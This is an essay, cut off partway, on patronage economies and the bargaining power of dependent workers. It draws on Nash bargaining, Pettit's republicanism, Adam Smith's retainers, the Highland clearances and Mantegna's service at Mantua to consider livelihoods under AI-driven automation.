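# Patronage economies: when livelihoods depended on a few owners' tastes, and what that suggests about work under AI

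## What a patronage economy is, and where bargaining power comes from

In a patronage economy, a group of people lives mainly on what a few wealthy owners choose to spend on them. The owners live on income from land or capital and can pay others out of it. An owner is a patron when he pays for work because he wants it for himself, rather than to sell at a profit. Medieval lords kept armed followers, Renaissance princes kept painters, and Victorian families kept cooks and housemaids. Artificial intelligence (AI) has brought the idea back into discussion because, if AI systems came to do most work more cheaply than people can, those who own no capital might again depend on what owners chose to buy from them.

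When people's income depends on the tastes of a few others, their protection depends largely on bargaining power, the ability to secure good terms. Their bargaining power is greater the better they could do elsewhere and the worse the owner would manage without them.

### Need and taste

An owner needs labour if his income or safety would fall without it, and has a taste for labour if he merely likes having it. The difference is clear when the workers leave. A mill owner who loses all his workers has no cloth to sell, while a duke who loses his painter goes without new paintings but keeps his income and safety.

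Most real cases fall somewhere between pure need and pure taste. Company towns, where one firm owned both the houses and the workplace, are closest to need, because the firm sold what the workers made. Domestic servants, court painters, and the musicians and writers who lived on a patron's favour are close to taste. Retainers, whom a lord fed, housed or paid in return for loyalty and general service, fall in between. Much of their service was display, but they also fought, and a lord without fighting men could lose his land. If the country grew peaceful, a lord's reason for keeping the same men could shift from need towards taste, even if they did nothing differently.

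In the short run, workers are probably safer when an owner needs their work than when the owner only likes it, since an owner who drops a taste gives up only a pleasure. But a need ends as soon as someone finds a cheaper way to get the same result, while a liking for a person's own work can outlast that. The human premium is the extra amount a buyer will pay because a person, rather than a machine, did the work. In 2025 and 2026, economists were debating how large it is.

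### Dependence, leaving and protesting

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that power is a property of a relation, so we shouldn't call people powerful without saying over whom. In his equation, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A can give, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere. Emerson's example was an employee with other job offers, who depends less on his present employer, provided he could take up those jobs without much difficulty. Dependence also runs the other way, so an owner who badly wants a particular singer depends on her too. Emerson counted wants of every kind, "from oil resources to ego-support", so an owner's strong taste gives a worker as much power as an equally strong need would, for as long as the taste lasts.

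From this he derived four ways in which a weaker party can reduce the imbalance. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger party provides, or find it elsewhere. He can make the stronger party value him more, which Emerson connected with giving the stronger party status, somewhat as a painter does when he makes his prince famous. Or he can join with others so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to. Emerson distinguished these from cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes his own values so that the demands on him hurt less. Cost reduction makes life easier for a retainer who comes to love his lord, but it doesn't reduce the lord's power over him.

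A person's outside option is the best they could get if their present arrangement ended. It is the main thing workers lose under monopsony, where a labour market has one buyer, or so few that they can hold wages down. A town with one mine is the obvious case, but employers can have this power in a large city as well. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) attributes it to a small number of firms, jobs that are poor substitutes for one another, and the difficulty of searching for work. Patrick Kline's *Labor Market Monopsony* describes the core of the theory as a mapping from workers' outside options to wages. CORE Econ's textbook unit *The firm and its employees* distinguishes an employer's power over wages from the power to make people do what they otherwise would not by threatening to dismiss them. A patron who pays generously can still have the second kind of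 power.

People who dislike their terms can leave and take their business elsewhere, or stay and complain in the hope of improvement. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, called these options exit and voice. Being unable to do either is a sign of oppression, according to Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a summary of his 1970 book. The political scientist Leonard Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that blocked exits can themselves set off collective protest, because people who cannot easily leave have a reason to organise. He disagrees with some writers after Hirschman, who concluded that all power comes from being able to leave easily.

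Schoppa's point fits an owner who needs labour better than one who has a taste for it. A strike at a mine stops the owner's income, so he has to weigh higher wages against lost coal sales. If footmen refuse to serve dinner, their employer loses some comfort. He may well settle, but he may also lose his taste for having footmen.

### The halfway wage

The mathematician John Nash gave the standard answer to how much an outside option is worth in money in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He imagined two rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences, and he measured each person's gain from a deal against what they would have without one. He then set conditions for a reasonable bargain. No other available deal may be better for both. If their positions are mirror images of each other, they should gain equally. If they would choose a deal from a wide range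 of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. Nash proved that only one outcome meets these conditions, the one that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible.

Apply this to a wage. Let $v$ be the most that the owner would pay, $b$ the worker's outside option and $w$ the wage. The worker gains $w - b$ and the owner gains $v - w$. The product $(w - b)(v - w)$ is largest when the two gains are equal, which gives

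$$w = \frac{v + b}{2}$$

In Nash's bargaining model, the wage lies halfway between the worker's outside option and the most the owner would pay. Nash considered only cases in which neither party can harm the other without consent, which excludes a lord who could burn down a man's house for refusing his terms.

Suppose an owner values a service at 100, and the owner and servant split the gain from the arrangement evenly. A servant who can earn 40 elsewhere gets 70, and one who can earn only 10 elsewhere gets 55 for the same work.

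Now suppose a machine can do the job for 30. The owner will no longer pay a person close to 100, because he can get the service for 30. The most he will pay a person is 30 plus whatever the human premium is worth to him. For the servant whose outside option is 10, the wage then depends on the machine's cost and the premium as follows.

| Machine's cost | Human premium | Most the owner will pay a person | Wage |
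|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 30 | 50 | 80 | 45 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | nobody hired |
| 5 | 50 | 55 | 32.5 |

Once the machine is available, the servant's pay no longer depends on the 100 the service is worth to the owner, but on how much more he would pay for her than for the machine. If the machine costs 5 and he would pay no premium for her, he would offer at most 5. She can earn 10 elsewhere, so they can't agree on a wage. With a premium of 50 she keeps the job, but her pay still falls from 45 to 32.5 as the machine gets cheaper, and it would be 30 if the machine were free. The example probably understates her loss, because it holds her outside option at 10. A machine that can do this owner's work can probably also do the work of the other households that might have hired her.

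How far should one trust the formula? The assumption of equal strength is the easiest to relax. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, use the general version, in which the wage is a weighted average of what the job is worth and what the worker could get outside it:

$$w = \varphi v + (1 - \varphi) b$$

The weight $\varphi$ is the worker's bargaining strength, and setting it to one half gives Nash's result. Jäger and colleagues estimate it at about 0.1, based on how little of a firm's extra earnings goes to its workers' pay. At 0.1, and with no machine, the invented servants would earn 46 and 19 instead of 70 and 55. So the weaker a worker's bargaining strength, the more her pay should follow her outside option.

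Jäger and colleagues found that higher unemployment benefits barely raised the pay of people in work. Austria raised benefits for some workers but not others in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001, and they compared the two groups' pay before and after each change. Under the standard model of wage bargaining, employed workers' pay should have risen by 24 to 48 cents for every extra dollar of benefit. It rose by less than one cent. The result was the same for low-paid workers and for those likely to face long unemployment, to whom the benefits should have mattered most.

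An older theory may explain part of this. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that an outside option affects a deal only if the person would really take it, and their experiment supported this. By their rule both invented servants would get 50, because neither would give up half of 100 for an offer of 40 or 10. Only an offer above 50 would raise a servant's wage. With no premium, the machine would lower the wage from 50 to 30, because the owner really would use it.

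Other jobs do seem to affect pay. Caldwell and Danieli (2024), in *Outside Options in the Labour Market*, estimated German workers' options from the range of jobs that similar people hold, allowing for commuting, skills and preferences. They found that differences in those options explain 20 per cent of the earnings gap between men and women. Taken with the Austrian result, this suggests that the halfway formula is a fair guide to which way pay moves but a poor guide to how much. It also suggests that workers gain more bargaining power from a second employer who would really hire them, such as another court in a painter's case, than from an income they could get without working.

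### The kind master

A person can have excellent terms that someone else can withdraw at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit has worked for some three decades on what is wrong with that. He is one of a group of political philosophers called republicans, after the Roman republic and not any modern party, who hold that being free means having no master. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination as being subject to someone who has the power to interfere at will in one's choices, whether or not he ever does so. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but lets him say what he likes at election time. The worker can then speak freely, but only because the employer permits it.

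Pettit thinks domination becomes clearly objectionable when it reaches what he calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house, making contracts and managing one's own affairs. He also notes that deferring to someone in the hope of winning their affection or patronage is not in itself a sign of domination. A painter who flatters a prince to get a commission is only trying to sell his work. On this account, the trouble starts when the prince could use the painter's livelihood to control the rest of the painter's life, such as whether he travels or what he says about the prince's war.

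The standard illustration is the kind master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slaveholder who mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, these slaves are freer than those of a cruel master. Republicans find that absurd, because the kind master can start whipping his slaves whenever he likes. Pettit's earlier *Republicanism* entry (2003) in the same encyclopedia describes people in this position as escaping ill treatment only by the "grace or favour" of the powerful. His favourite literary example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald denies her nothing, as Prospect's review of Pettit's *Just Freedom* notes, but she still lives under his control.

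Niko Kolodny, a philosopher whose own theory centres on social inferiority, thinks that this makes too much of mere possibilities. He asks why it should trouble anyone that the master behaves badly in some imaginary world. Pettit answers that the possibility of a stranger one day gaining power over you is a risk like any other, but your present master's ability to ruin you this afternoon is a fact about him now, however unlikely he is to use it. Pettit's argument seems stronger, at least where patronage is concerned. The invented servant, for example, earns 45 because her employer puts a premium of 50 on having a person about the house. If he stops caring about that, her wage falls to 20, whether or not he is cruel or even notices.

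Pettit's remedy is law, including welfare laws for people whose skills a new technology has made redundant, so that nobody can exploit their plight to dominate them through a contract. Such an income might not raise wages, as it didn't in Austria, but it could still make it easier to refuse a bad master. The Stanford Encyclopedia's current entry warns that people can also come to depend on the officials who hand out the aid, which is why some republicans favour an unconditional basic income.

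Republicans accept that a kind master's slaves live better, but they treat material welfare and freedom from domination as different measures, and a gain on one need not be a gain on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a slave who slowly learns to read his master's moods and so stays on his good side. His life improves, but he is no freer than before. The same entry treats republican freedom as one good among several, which can conflict with others. So a musician could rationally prefer a warm room in a generous prince's palace to a cold one of his own.

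## Lords and retainers, and why lords stopped keeping them

A medieval retainer could have a generous master and very little say over his own life. The Scottish economist Adam Smith argued in *How the Commerce of the Towns Contributed to the Improvement*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), that lords kept so many retainers because they had nothing better to spend their income on, and dismissed them once merchants offered something better. He thought the order and personal liberty that followed were by far the most important effects of trade, though nobody had intended them.

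### A surplus with nowhere to go

Smith starts with a lord whose land grows more food than the people working it eat. In a country without foreign trade or fine manufactures, the lord can't exchange the surplus for anything he wants, and he can't eat it all himself. All he can do with it is feed other people, a thousand of them if there is enough. Smith's examples include Thomas Becket, who spread clean hay on the floor of his hall so that knights who couldn't find a seat wouldn't spoil their clothes. The Earl of Warwick supposedly fed thirty thousand people a day at his manors, though Smith thought the number might be exaggerated.

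The people at these tables had nothing to give in return for their food, so they had to obey the lord, just as soldiers obey the prince who pays them. Tenants were hardly freer. A Highland family might pay half a crown or a lamb as rent for land that fed it, and the landlord could turn the family out when he liked. Smith saw this cheap land as another way of feeding dependants, in their own houses instead of the lord's. Because everyone on the estate relied on him, the lord became their judge in peacetime and their commander in war. Smith thought a king would have needed almost as much effort to collect a small debt on a great lord's land as to put down a civil war.

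Smith's best example was a recent one, Donald Cameron of Lochiel, a chief in the western Highlands whose rents, Smith wrote, never came to more than £500 a year. Lochiel tried criminals without any legal authority to do so, and he took 800 of his own people into the rising of 1745, the last attempt to put the exiled Stuart family back on the throne. Elsewhere in the chapter, Smith reckons that £10,000 a year could maintain a thousand families, or £10 for each, so Lochiel's £500 would have kept only fifty. He could raise 800 men because he let the people who lived on his land keep most of its produce.

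The £500 is hard to check because few records of how the estate was run before 1745 survive, according to High Life Highland's *Cameron of Lochiel estate papers* (2015). Lochiel was a careful bargainer. He joined the rising only after Prince Charles had guaranteed him the full value of his estate if the rising failed, as the biographical article *Donald Cameron of Lochiel* describes.

### The diamond buckles

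Trade then gave lords goods that they could enjoy alone. Smith wrote that a lord would exchange what could have maintained a thousand men for a year, and the authority he gained by feeding them, for a pair of diamond buckles. He put this down to vanity and greed, and thought the maxim of the powerful in every age was "All for ourselves and nothing for other people."

A man with £10,000 a year once kept a thousand families, all of them at his command. In Adam Smith's day, a man could spend the same income while directly keeping fewer than twenty people. He might have ten footmen, whom Smith called "not worth the commanding". Elsewhere in *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith classed servants' work as unproductive.

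The rich man's money still supported a great many people, and Smith thought it might even support more than before. The price of the buckles covered the wages of the workmen who had collected and prepared the materials, and their employers' profits. But the buyer supplied perhaps a tenth of one man's living, a hundredth of another's and less than a thousandth of a third's. If a jeweller earns £50 a year from a thousand customers who each spend a shilling, offending one of them loses him a shilling. A retainer who offended his lord could lose his food and lodging. Smith concluded that a tradesman is somewhat obliged to all his customers but doesn't absolutely depend on any one of them.

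Lords who wanted more money to spend dismissed their retainers and then the tenants they could do without. Smith called this "the removal of the unnecessary mouths". It left larger farms, which paid more rent. When landlords wanted still more rent, the remaining tenants would pay it only in return for long leases, which gave them time to recover what they spent on improving the land. A tenant with a long lease owed his landlord only the rent and whatever else the lease laid down, and wouldn't risk his life for the landlord. Smith concluded that the great lords had sold their power for "trinkets and baubles".

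The retainers who lost their living when lords took to buying jewellery were not necessarily the people who gained independence. A young retainer who could learn a trade might in time have had a thousand customers of his own, but Smith doesn't trace what happened to the retainers, and he mentions complaints of depopulation only in passing. The jeweller's independence came only from the number of his customers, who were as vain as any lord. Having many customers protects him when one of them changes his mind, but much less when a new fashion or a cheaper method reaches all of them at about the same time.

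### English laws against private retinues

Smith believed that law had failed to curb the great lords and that trade had quietly done so. England is a good place to test this because its parliaments legislated about retainers for more than a century.

Many English lords of the later Middle Ages paid their followers instead of feeding them in the hall. They gave fees and livery (clothes or badges that marked a man as theirs) in return for administrative, military or legal service (McKelvie 2012, *The Legality of Bastard Feudalism*). The Victorian historian Charles Plummer named this arrangement bastard feudalism and thought it thoroughly corrupt. K. B. McFarlane, who reshaped the subject in the 1940s, saw it as ordinary payment for service that benefited both sides, and most later historians have followed him.

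McFarlane's view raises two difficulties for Smith. These retainers gave something in return for what they received. And lords who paid fees in money could have spent it on other things, yet they went on buying followers. They presumably did so because followers were useful, and one use was to win lawsuits. In an ordinance of 1390, reprinted in *Richard II*, a collection of that king's statutes, the king acknowledged complaints from his parliaments of "great and outrageous oppression" by people who interfered in lawsuits and inquests, many of them emboldened by belonging to a lord's retinue.

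The Ames Foundation's chronology of English law lists further statutes in 1399, 1429, 1461 and 1468, several of which added exceptions, such as one for soldiers in the king's wars. Parliament gradually limited livery, and later fees, to a lord's family, household servants and legal advisers. McKelvie stresses that it regulated retaining but never outlawed it. His later book, *Bastard Feudalism, English Society and the Law*, counts 336 prosecutions over 130 years, fewer than three a year for the whole kingdom. Henry VII accepted most private retinues and pursued only the most extreme cases, despite his reputation for crushing them. One of the lords he pursued was Lord Bergavenny, whom he fined £70,650 in 1507. In April 1550 the government of the young Edward VI licensed 31 men to keep 2,340 retainers beyond what the statutes allowed.

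So Smith was probably right that the laws didn't end the practice by themselves. Parliament repealed them in 1628, when few people still saw private retinues as a danger. But lords also had less military use for followers by then. Henry VIII took at least 36,000 soldiers to Boulogne in 1544, and a lord's few dozen men mattered little beside an army of that size. Over the century, the crown also came to rely more on county militias than on noblemen's followings. Smith argued that lords dismissed their men to spend the money on luxuries such as buckles, and lost their power as a result. Some may have dismissed their men partly because keeping them no longer brought much power.

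### The Highlands after 1746

The change came later in the Scottish Highlands and left far more estate papers behind. The government's army defeated the Stuart rising at Culloden in 1746, and some forty clan chiefs lost their lands, according to the West Highland Museum's *Map of the forfeited lands*. Lochiel's family recovered theirs in 1784. The state ended private warfare, so chiefs no longer needed fighting men and lost their main reason for letting a farm for a lamb a year. The historian Tom Devine (1987) writes that landlords could then more easily treat land as a source of income.

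But he warns against making too much of the battle. Large changes in Highland farming began two decades or more after Culloden, when industrial towns' demand for cattle, wool and other Highland goods was growing fast. *The Tacksmen and Their Successors* records that the old system of tenancies ended in 1737, eight years before the rising, on the lands that the ninth Earl of Argyll had taken from the MacLeans in the seventeenth century. Clans had also been fighting one another less. Mackillop (1995), in *Military Recruiting in the Scottish Highlands 1739-1815*, dates their last battle to 1688 and points out that chiefs could never keep men in arms for long, because the same men had to bring in the harvest. Men deserted the Stuart army in 1745 after its first victory, with the harvest well advanced. Their harvest work is another reason to doubt Smith's picture of dependants who gave nothing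 for their keep.

Smith's explanation is still partly right. Devine lists the rising cost of keeping up a social position in an age of competitive display among the pressures on landlords. This is the kind of spending Smith illustrated with diamond buckles. But landlords who wanted to spend more also needed more income from poor land, and after about 1760 they increasingly turned to sheep. The accepted ratio was one shepherd to 600 sheep. In winter the flocks needed the low ground, where people lived and grew their food. Most of the new sheep farmers came from further south, because the business took more capital than local tenants had.

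Sheep let these landlords get their income without the people, much as the cheap machine let the employer do without the invented servant. The tenants' outside options were poor too, and the vast majority held their land from year to year rather than on the long leases Smith expected. On some estates a third to a half of the people were subtenants, who paid the landlord nothing directly. To remove any of them, he needed only a writ from the local sheriff court.

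### Land for sons

Between the 1750s and about 1800, war gave Highland tenants some bargaining power back. Britain needed soldiers, and ministers in London believed that Highland chiefs could still call out their clans. Mackillop argues that the clans no longer worked that way and that landlords had good reason not to say so. A landlord who raised a regiment from the young men on his estate received army commissions for his family and friends, along with pay and political favour. By the mid-1770s the government was spending £171,500 a year on its Highland forces.

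Their families could therefore ask for something in return. On the Sutherland estate, in the far north, a family with a son in the third Sutherland Fencibles, a home-defence regiment, got a five-year lease, and a family with a son in the 93rd Regiment got a seven-year one. In 1777 the Duke of Gordon, expecting to recruit, decided not to let farms to Lowland sheep farmers. In 1801 the chief of Glengarry offered to accept rents a tenth lower than sheep farmers would pay, and told the government that he wanted to preserve the estate's supply of soldiers. The Earl of Seaforth's estate at Lochalsh brought in £1,299 a year when its managers thought it could bring in £1,800, though they may have inflated the higher figure to attract a buyer.

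How much a family could get depended on what else the landlord could do with the land. On the small estate of Lochbuie, on the island of Mull, seventy-one men who had refused to supply recruits signed a declaration in 1795 that they would leave their farms. Losing them all at once would have badly damaged the laird's income, and the farms still had tenants in 1804. When the Sutherland tenants jointly refused to supply recruits in 1799, the estate's manager casually mentioned sheep farming, and they gave in. The threat was believable because the Sutherland family had money to invest in sheep.

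Some of these gains came from other tenants. Landless labourers and servants made up less than a quarter of the men on the Duke of Atholl's estate but nearly half of its recruits, and recruits like these also wanted land. To make room for recruits' families, Lord Macdonald's managers in Skye took land from existing farms, and one substantial tenant emigrated after losing part of his farm. Landlords did not always keep their word either. In 1778 Macdonald promised in writing that recruits or their families could stay on their holdings for life if they paid the rent. He later moved some of them off that land, but he never evicted them from the estate.

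From 1797 the government turned increasingly to compulsory service, and landlords lost their profit from recruiting. Mackillop believes this helped lead them to favour emigration. His work adds a good deal to Smith's account, which attributes the decline of retainers almost entirely to trade. In the Highlands the state kept up landlords' need for men for two generations and then removed it. Where recruiting was strong, it delayed large-scale sheep farming, in some places until leases ran out after 1800. The Sutherland regiment's seven-year leases ran from 1800 to 1807, and large-scale eviction in Sutherland began the year they ended.

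### Sutherland, 1807 to 1820

The first removals moved ninety families from the parishes of Farr and Lairg to smaller plots about fifteen miles away. They had to pull down their houses, carry the timber with them and leave their crops in the ground, according to a hostile Victorian account on Electric Scotland. Larger removals followed in the long valleys of Strathnaver and Kildonan. Fairhurst's *The Surveys for the Sutherland Clearances 1813-1820* estimates from a contemporary's figures that at least three hundred families had to leave Strathnaver alone. The National Library of Scotland's *Height of Sutherland Clearances* puts the worst years between 1814 and 1820.

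Devine estimates that the estate moved a total of 8,000 to 9,000 people to the coast between about 1810 and 1825. Undiscovered Scotland, a popular guide, gives a figure as high as 15,000 for 1811 to 1821, but Devine's is probably safer. In the nine years from 1811, the number of sheep in the county rose from about 15,000 to 130,000. At one shepherd to 600 sheep, 130,000 sheep needed only about 220 men.

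In 1813 the people of Kildonan tried to use their men's military service, the last thing they had to bargain with, to stop the clearance of their valley. They declared that their brothers and sons were fighting Napoleon and that they would allow no sheep in. They chose a pensioner of the 93rd Regiment to carry their petition to the Countess of Sutherland, but the clearance went ahead.

Most of the evicted families didn't leave the county at first. The estate gave them lots of about two acres on the coast, at Bettyhill, Strathy and Helmsdale. Fairhurst explains that the managers kept the lots small on purpose, so that the settlers would have to earn part of their living by fishing, though they knew little about the sea. Others emigrated. Settlers from Kildonan gave its name to what is now a suburb of Winnipeg, Canada, as Glen Discovery recounts. Some people may have gone south to the industrial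 towns, where Smith's independent tradesman was most likely to be found. For a Gaelic-speaking tenant farmer, becoming a tradesman like that meant leaving home, learning a trade and competing with people who already had one.

Life in the valleys had also been hard. Fairhurst surveyed the ruins of Rosal, a Strathnaver township that the estate cleared for a sheep farm in or soon after 1814. He found that its people had lived in long turf-walled houses with earth floors and cattle at one end, and he judged their standard of living very low. Devine also holds that the Highlands were poor before the evictions.

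Landlords on the west coast and in the islands did want people for a time, because they needed thousands of workers to burn seaweed into kelp, an alkali used in making soap and glass. They broke up the old shared farms into small plots to hold these workers, and by 1815 the kelp trade employed 25,000 to 30,000 people. Then the chemical industry found cheaper sources of alkali, the government removed the duty on salt, and the trade collapsed. Landlords no longer needed the people on the plots, many of whom relied on them for food during the famines that followed. From about 1840 landlords offered many of these people a choice between eviction and a paid passage abroad. In the potato famine years of 1846 to 1856, landlords and charities helped about 16,000 people emigrate.

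The Crofters' Holdings Act of 1886 finally gave the remaining smallholders, the crofters, the right to stay on their land, which neither Smith's long leases nor their sons' service had secured for them. In 1883, as the London Review of Books' *Set Adrift upon the World* describes, Angus MacKay had told a royal commission about his family's eviction from Strathnaver sixty-nine years earlier. Other witnesses said that landlords had promised land to parents in return for their sons' service. Mackillop argues that this history of service gave a Liberal government wary of interfering with property the justification it wanted, even though the army had long since stopped relying on Highland recruits.

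## Court painters and their princes, 1450 to 1650

Italian princes of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries wanted particular painters, because magnificent art helped to show that a family was fit to rule and few people could make it. The best painters could therefore bargain with a prince in ways that few Highland tenants could with a landlord who needed recruits and could take almost any young man on his estate. But once a painter moved to court, his livelihood depended on the favour of one man, who was usually also the local ruler and judge.

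### Life in a prince's household

A court painter joined the prince's household and received a salary, housing and a clothing allowance, and often grain and firewood. Smarthistory's *The Italian renaissance court artist* describes how a generous prince might add land, a tax exemption, a title, a dowry for the painter's daughter or the use of the court doctor. Sofonisba Anguissola, a noblewoman, never sold her paintings but gave them away, since selling them would have lowered her rank. She eventually became a lady-in-waiting to the Queen of Spain, whom she taught to paint.

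In return, the painter did whatever the prince asked. In Milan, Leonardo da Vinci designed weapons and built a mechanical lion to amuse a visiting king. Court artists also designed sugar sculptures for banquets, and flags and liveries for their patrons' armies. They could not easily refuse dull work, and their salaries often came late or not at all, according to Achieving the Dream's *Defining Art from the Medieval Period to Today*. The sculptor Leone Leoni wrote proudly that the emperor Charles V chatted with him for two or three hours at a time. In the same letter he complained of being poor, though he added that he served for honour.

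In a republic such as Florence, a painter normally had to belong to a guild, an association that controlled a trade in its town. Florentine painters joined the guild of physicians and pharmacists, as Federico Etro (2018) notes in *The Economics of Renaissance Art*. Guilds supported their members, maintained standards and limited competition. A painter who entered a prince's service no longer had to follow guild rules but probably lost the guild's support as well.

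The Florentine painter also had to find his own clients, who could be as demanding as any prince. They usually fixed the subject, size and price, and sometimes the number of figures, in advance before a notary. *Patrons & Artists in Renaissance Italy* (Cartwright, 2020) quotes a contract made at Padua in 1466 in which the painter guaranteed his work for at least twenty-five years. But a Florentine painter who quarrelled with one client could still earn a living from the others, much as Smith's jeweller could.

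Court painters didn't have to look for customers, which the J. Paul Getty Museum (2015) credits with giving them time to try new materials and styles. The art historian Martin Warnke argues in *The Court Artist* that the courts, more than the cities, raised painters from craftsmen to people respected for their minds. Andrea Mantegna's career supports his argument. Mantegna was the son of a small farmer and became a knight and a friend of princes, though that respect did little to get his salary paid.

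### Mantegna at Mantua

By his mid-twenties Mantegna was the most admired painter in northern Italy. Lodovico Gonzaga, marquis of the small state of Mantua, began writing to him at Padua in 1456. The marquis offered fifteen ducats a month, lodging, firewood, enough wheat for a household of six, and a boat to fetch them, as Julia Cartwright (1881) recounts in *Mantegna and Francia*. Mantegna kept him waiting for three years. He first had to finish an altarpiece for an abbot in Verona, then asked for six more months, and then for time to paint a small picture for the governor of Padua. The marquis answered each delay with more promises. Mantegna moved in late 1459 and served the family for 46 years.

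He probably never bargained from a stronger position than in those three years. He had paying clients, and the marquis, who had already failed to attract the sculptor Donatello, could only ask.

In December 1463 Mantegna wrote that he had received no salary for four months. The marquis, Lodovico, sent thirty ducats the same day, half of what he owed at the original rate, and promised the rest soon. Lodovico hired himself out as a general, and Cruttwell (1901), in *Andrea Mantegna*, writes that peace left his treasury empty. He also loved building. He was otherwise a considerate employer, who advanced Mantegna a hundred ducats to improve his house and patiently looked into his many quarrels. When Mantegna accused a neighbour of stealing five hundred quinces, the neighbour said that the painter was at law with five neighbours at once. The marquis investigated and decided that someone else had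 taken the fruit.

Andrea Mantegna's work for the marquis of Mantua ranged from drawing a pair of guinea fowl for a tapestry to painting the Gonzaga family on the walls of a room in their castle. He finished the room in 1474, and two years later the marquis gave him land in the city, where he began building an expensive house.

On 13 May 1478 Mantegna wrote to Lodovico Gonzaga, the marquis of Mantua, to complain that he still didn't have the estate Lodovico had promised him five years earlier (translated in Italian Renaissance Learning Resources, *Mantegna complains to Lodovico Gonzaga*). Mantegna valued the estate at 800 ducats, almost four and a half years' pay at his starting salary. Lodovico had also promised to help him with a further 600 ducats and with building the house. Mantegna reminded him that he had come to Mantua against the advice of others, so that Lodovico could boast of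 having what no other lord in Italy had. Many people in Italy thought he was swimming in milk, he wrote, but he was getting older, he had a daughter to marry off, and he was worse off than when he arrived.

Italian Renaissance Learning Resources advises reading the letter skeptically, because Mantegna was known to be prickly. But Lodovico didn't dispute the debt. He apologised and promised to pay even if he had to sell his own possessions. He didn't have the money, and his jewels were already in pawn. He died about three weeks later.

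Mantegna now depended on whether the heir, Federico Gonzaga, would honour his predecessor's promises. Federico did so generously, paying Mantegna's debts and freeing his estates from the land tax. He also put up with Mantegna's refusals. When Mantegna wouldn't paint a portrait of the Duchess of Milan, Federico wrote to her that painters of this quality were capricious and one had to take what they chose to give.

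Federico died in 1484, leaving the state to a boy, and Mantegna offered his services to Lorenzo de' Medici, the dominant figure in Florence, who had visited his studio the year before. No reply survives. But the new marquis, Francesco, valued Mantegna as much as Federico had. He knighted him and in 1488 lent him to Pope Innocent VIII, who had given him only his board after a year's work. Mantegna wrote home from Rome that he was a child of the house of Gonzaga and would serve no other prince.

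He had kept his old house in Padua, perhaps meaning to go back. In 1492 Francesco gave him more land, free of tax, and he sold the house and settled in Mantua for good.

Early in 1506, when Mantegna owed money on another house, he offered his favourite antique, a Roman bust of Faustina, to Francesco's wife, Isabella d'Este, for a hundred ducats. She left his letter unanswered until the summer, when plague was ravaging Mantua, and then sent her secretary to get the price down. Mantegna refused to take less. He died that September, and Francesco's brother, a bishop, seized the pictures in his studio to pay for Mantegna's burial chapel, although Mantegna's sons needed them to settle his debts.

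All three marquises seem to have been fond of Mantegna, and he lived expensively. But even a ruler who liked him could run out of money, and he had no practical way of making a ruler pay. Most of what the Gonzagas gave him was land in or near Mantua, so the more of it he had, the more he would have lost by leaving.

### When the prince died or fell

Mantegna was right to worry in 1484, because the vows of loyalty that bound servants to a prince ended when the prince died. A successor who wanted to show continuity would keep his predecessor's artists, as the Gonzagas did, while one who wanted a break with the past might dismiss them. Courts also let artists go when their style looked old-fashioned, according to the J. Paul Getty Museum.

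According to Smarthistory, the Sforza, who ruled Milan, often failed to pay their artists. Leonardo still served them for almost twenty years, and returned to Florence when their regime fell. In 1516 Francis I of France invited him to his court, probably more for the honour of having him than for any work he might still do, and Leonardo served him until he died. A less famous painter would have faced the same unpaid salary in Milan, but probably would not have received a king's invitation.

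### Rival bidders

Leonardo could move because Italy had many courts and cities competing for prestige, and foreign kings wanted Italian artists too. In 1546 Francis I reportedly offered Michelangelo 3,000 ducats to travel to France, about what Michelangelo had earned for painting the Sistine Chapel ceiling. He was past seventy and stayed in Rome. He had worked for one pope after another, including political rivals, because each of them wanted him.

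A painter kept this kind of fame when he changed employers, which is probably one reason why painters were so keen to sign their work. Mantegna was famous too, and other rulers pressed him to work for them, yet his salary still fell behind. Under the rule that Binmore and colleagues tested, an outside offer improves a person's terms only if he would take it. Mantegna had a family, a half-built house and an estate still owed to him, so Lodovico had little reason to think he would leave.

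Other buyers also protected painters against a client who disliked a picture or underpaid for it. In 1483 Leonardo and two partners took on the *Virgin of the Rocks* for a religious body in Milan. They asked for a bonus of 100 ducats, the client offered 25, and the dispute lasted until 1508. Etro thinks Leonardo probably sold the first version to a private buyer, perhaps the duke, and painted a second for the client. In 1601 a church in Rome commissioned a *Death of the Virgin* from Caravaggio, and its monks were scandalised by how ordinary his figures looked. The Duke of Mantua bought it at a high price on the advice of his court painter, Peter Paul Rubens.

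Once the Medici became dominant in sixteenth-century Florence, the other noble families had less reason to outdo one another. Etro connects this with a fall in commissions there, and notes that commissions held up for a long time in Venice, where many families still competed for power.

### Did painters' prices follow the market?

If painters could sell wherever they were best paid, a painter of a given quality should have earned about the same everywhere. Etro tested this on more than 300 Italian paintings commissioned between 1285 and 1550. He had enough detail for statistical analysis on 248 of them, by 92 painters, and measured each price by how much unskilled labour it would have bought. He then ran hedonic regressions, which estimate how much each feature of an item contributes to its price. Apart from a term for small towns, his fullest version is

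$$p = \alpha + \varphi_t + \theta_j + \beta X + \alpha_1 A + \alpha_2 A^2 + \delta_d + \varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the logarithm of the real price and $\alpha$ a constant. The term $\varphi_t$ stands for the decade, $\theta_j$ for the painter and $\delta_d$ for the region where the painting went. $X$ covers features such as area and number of figures, $A$ is the painter's age, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the rest fails to explain. Because $\theta_j$ takes out the painter's own standing, $\delta_d$ shows whether the same painter earned more in Rome than in Tuscany.

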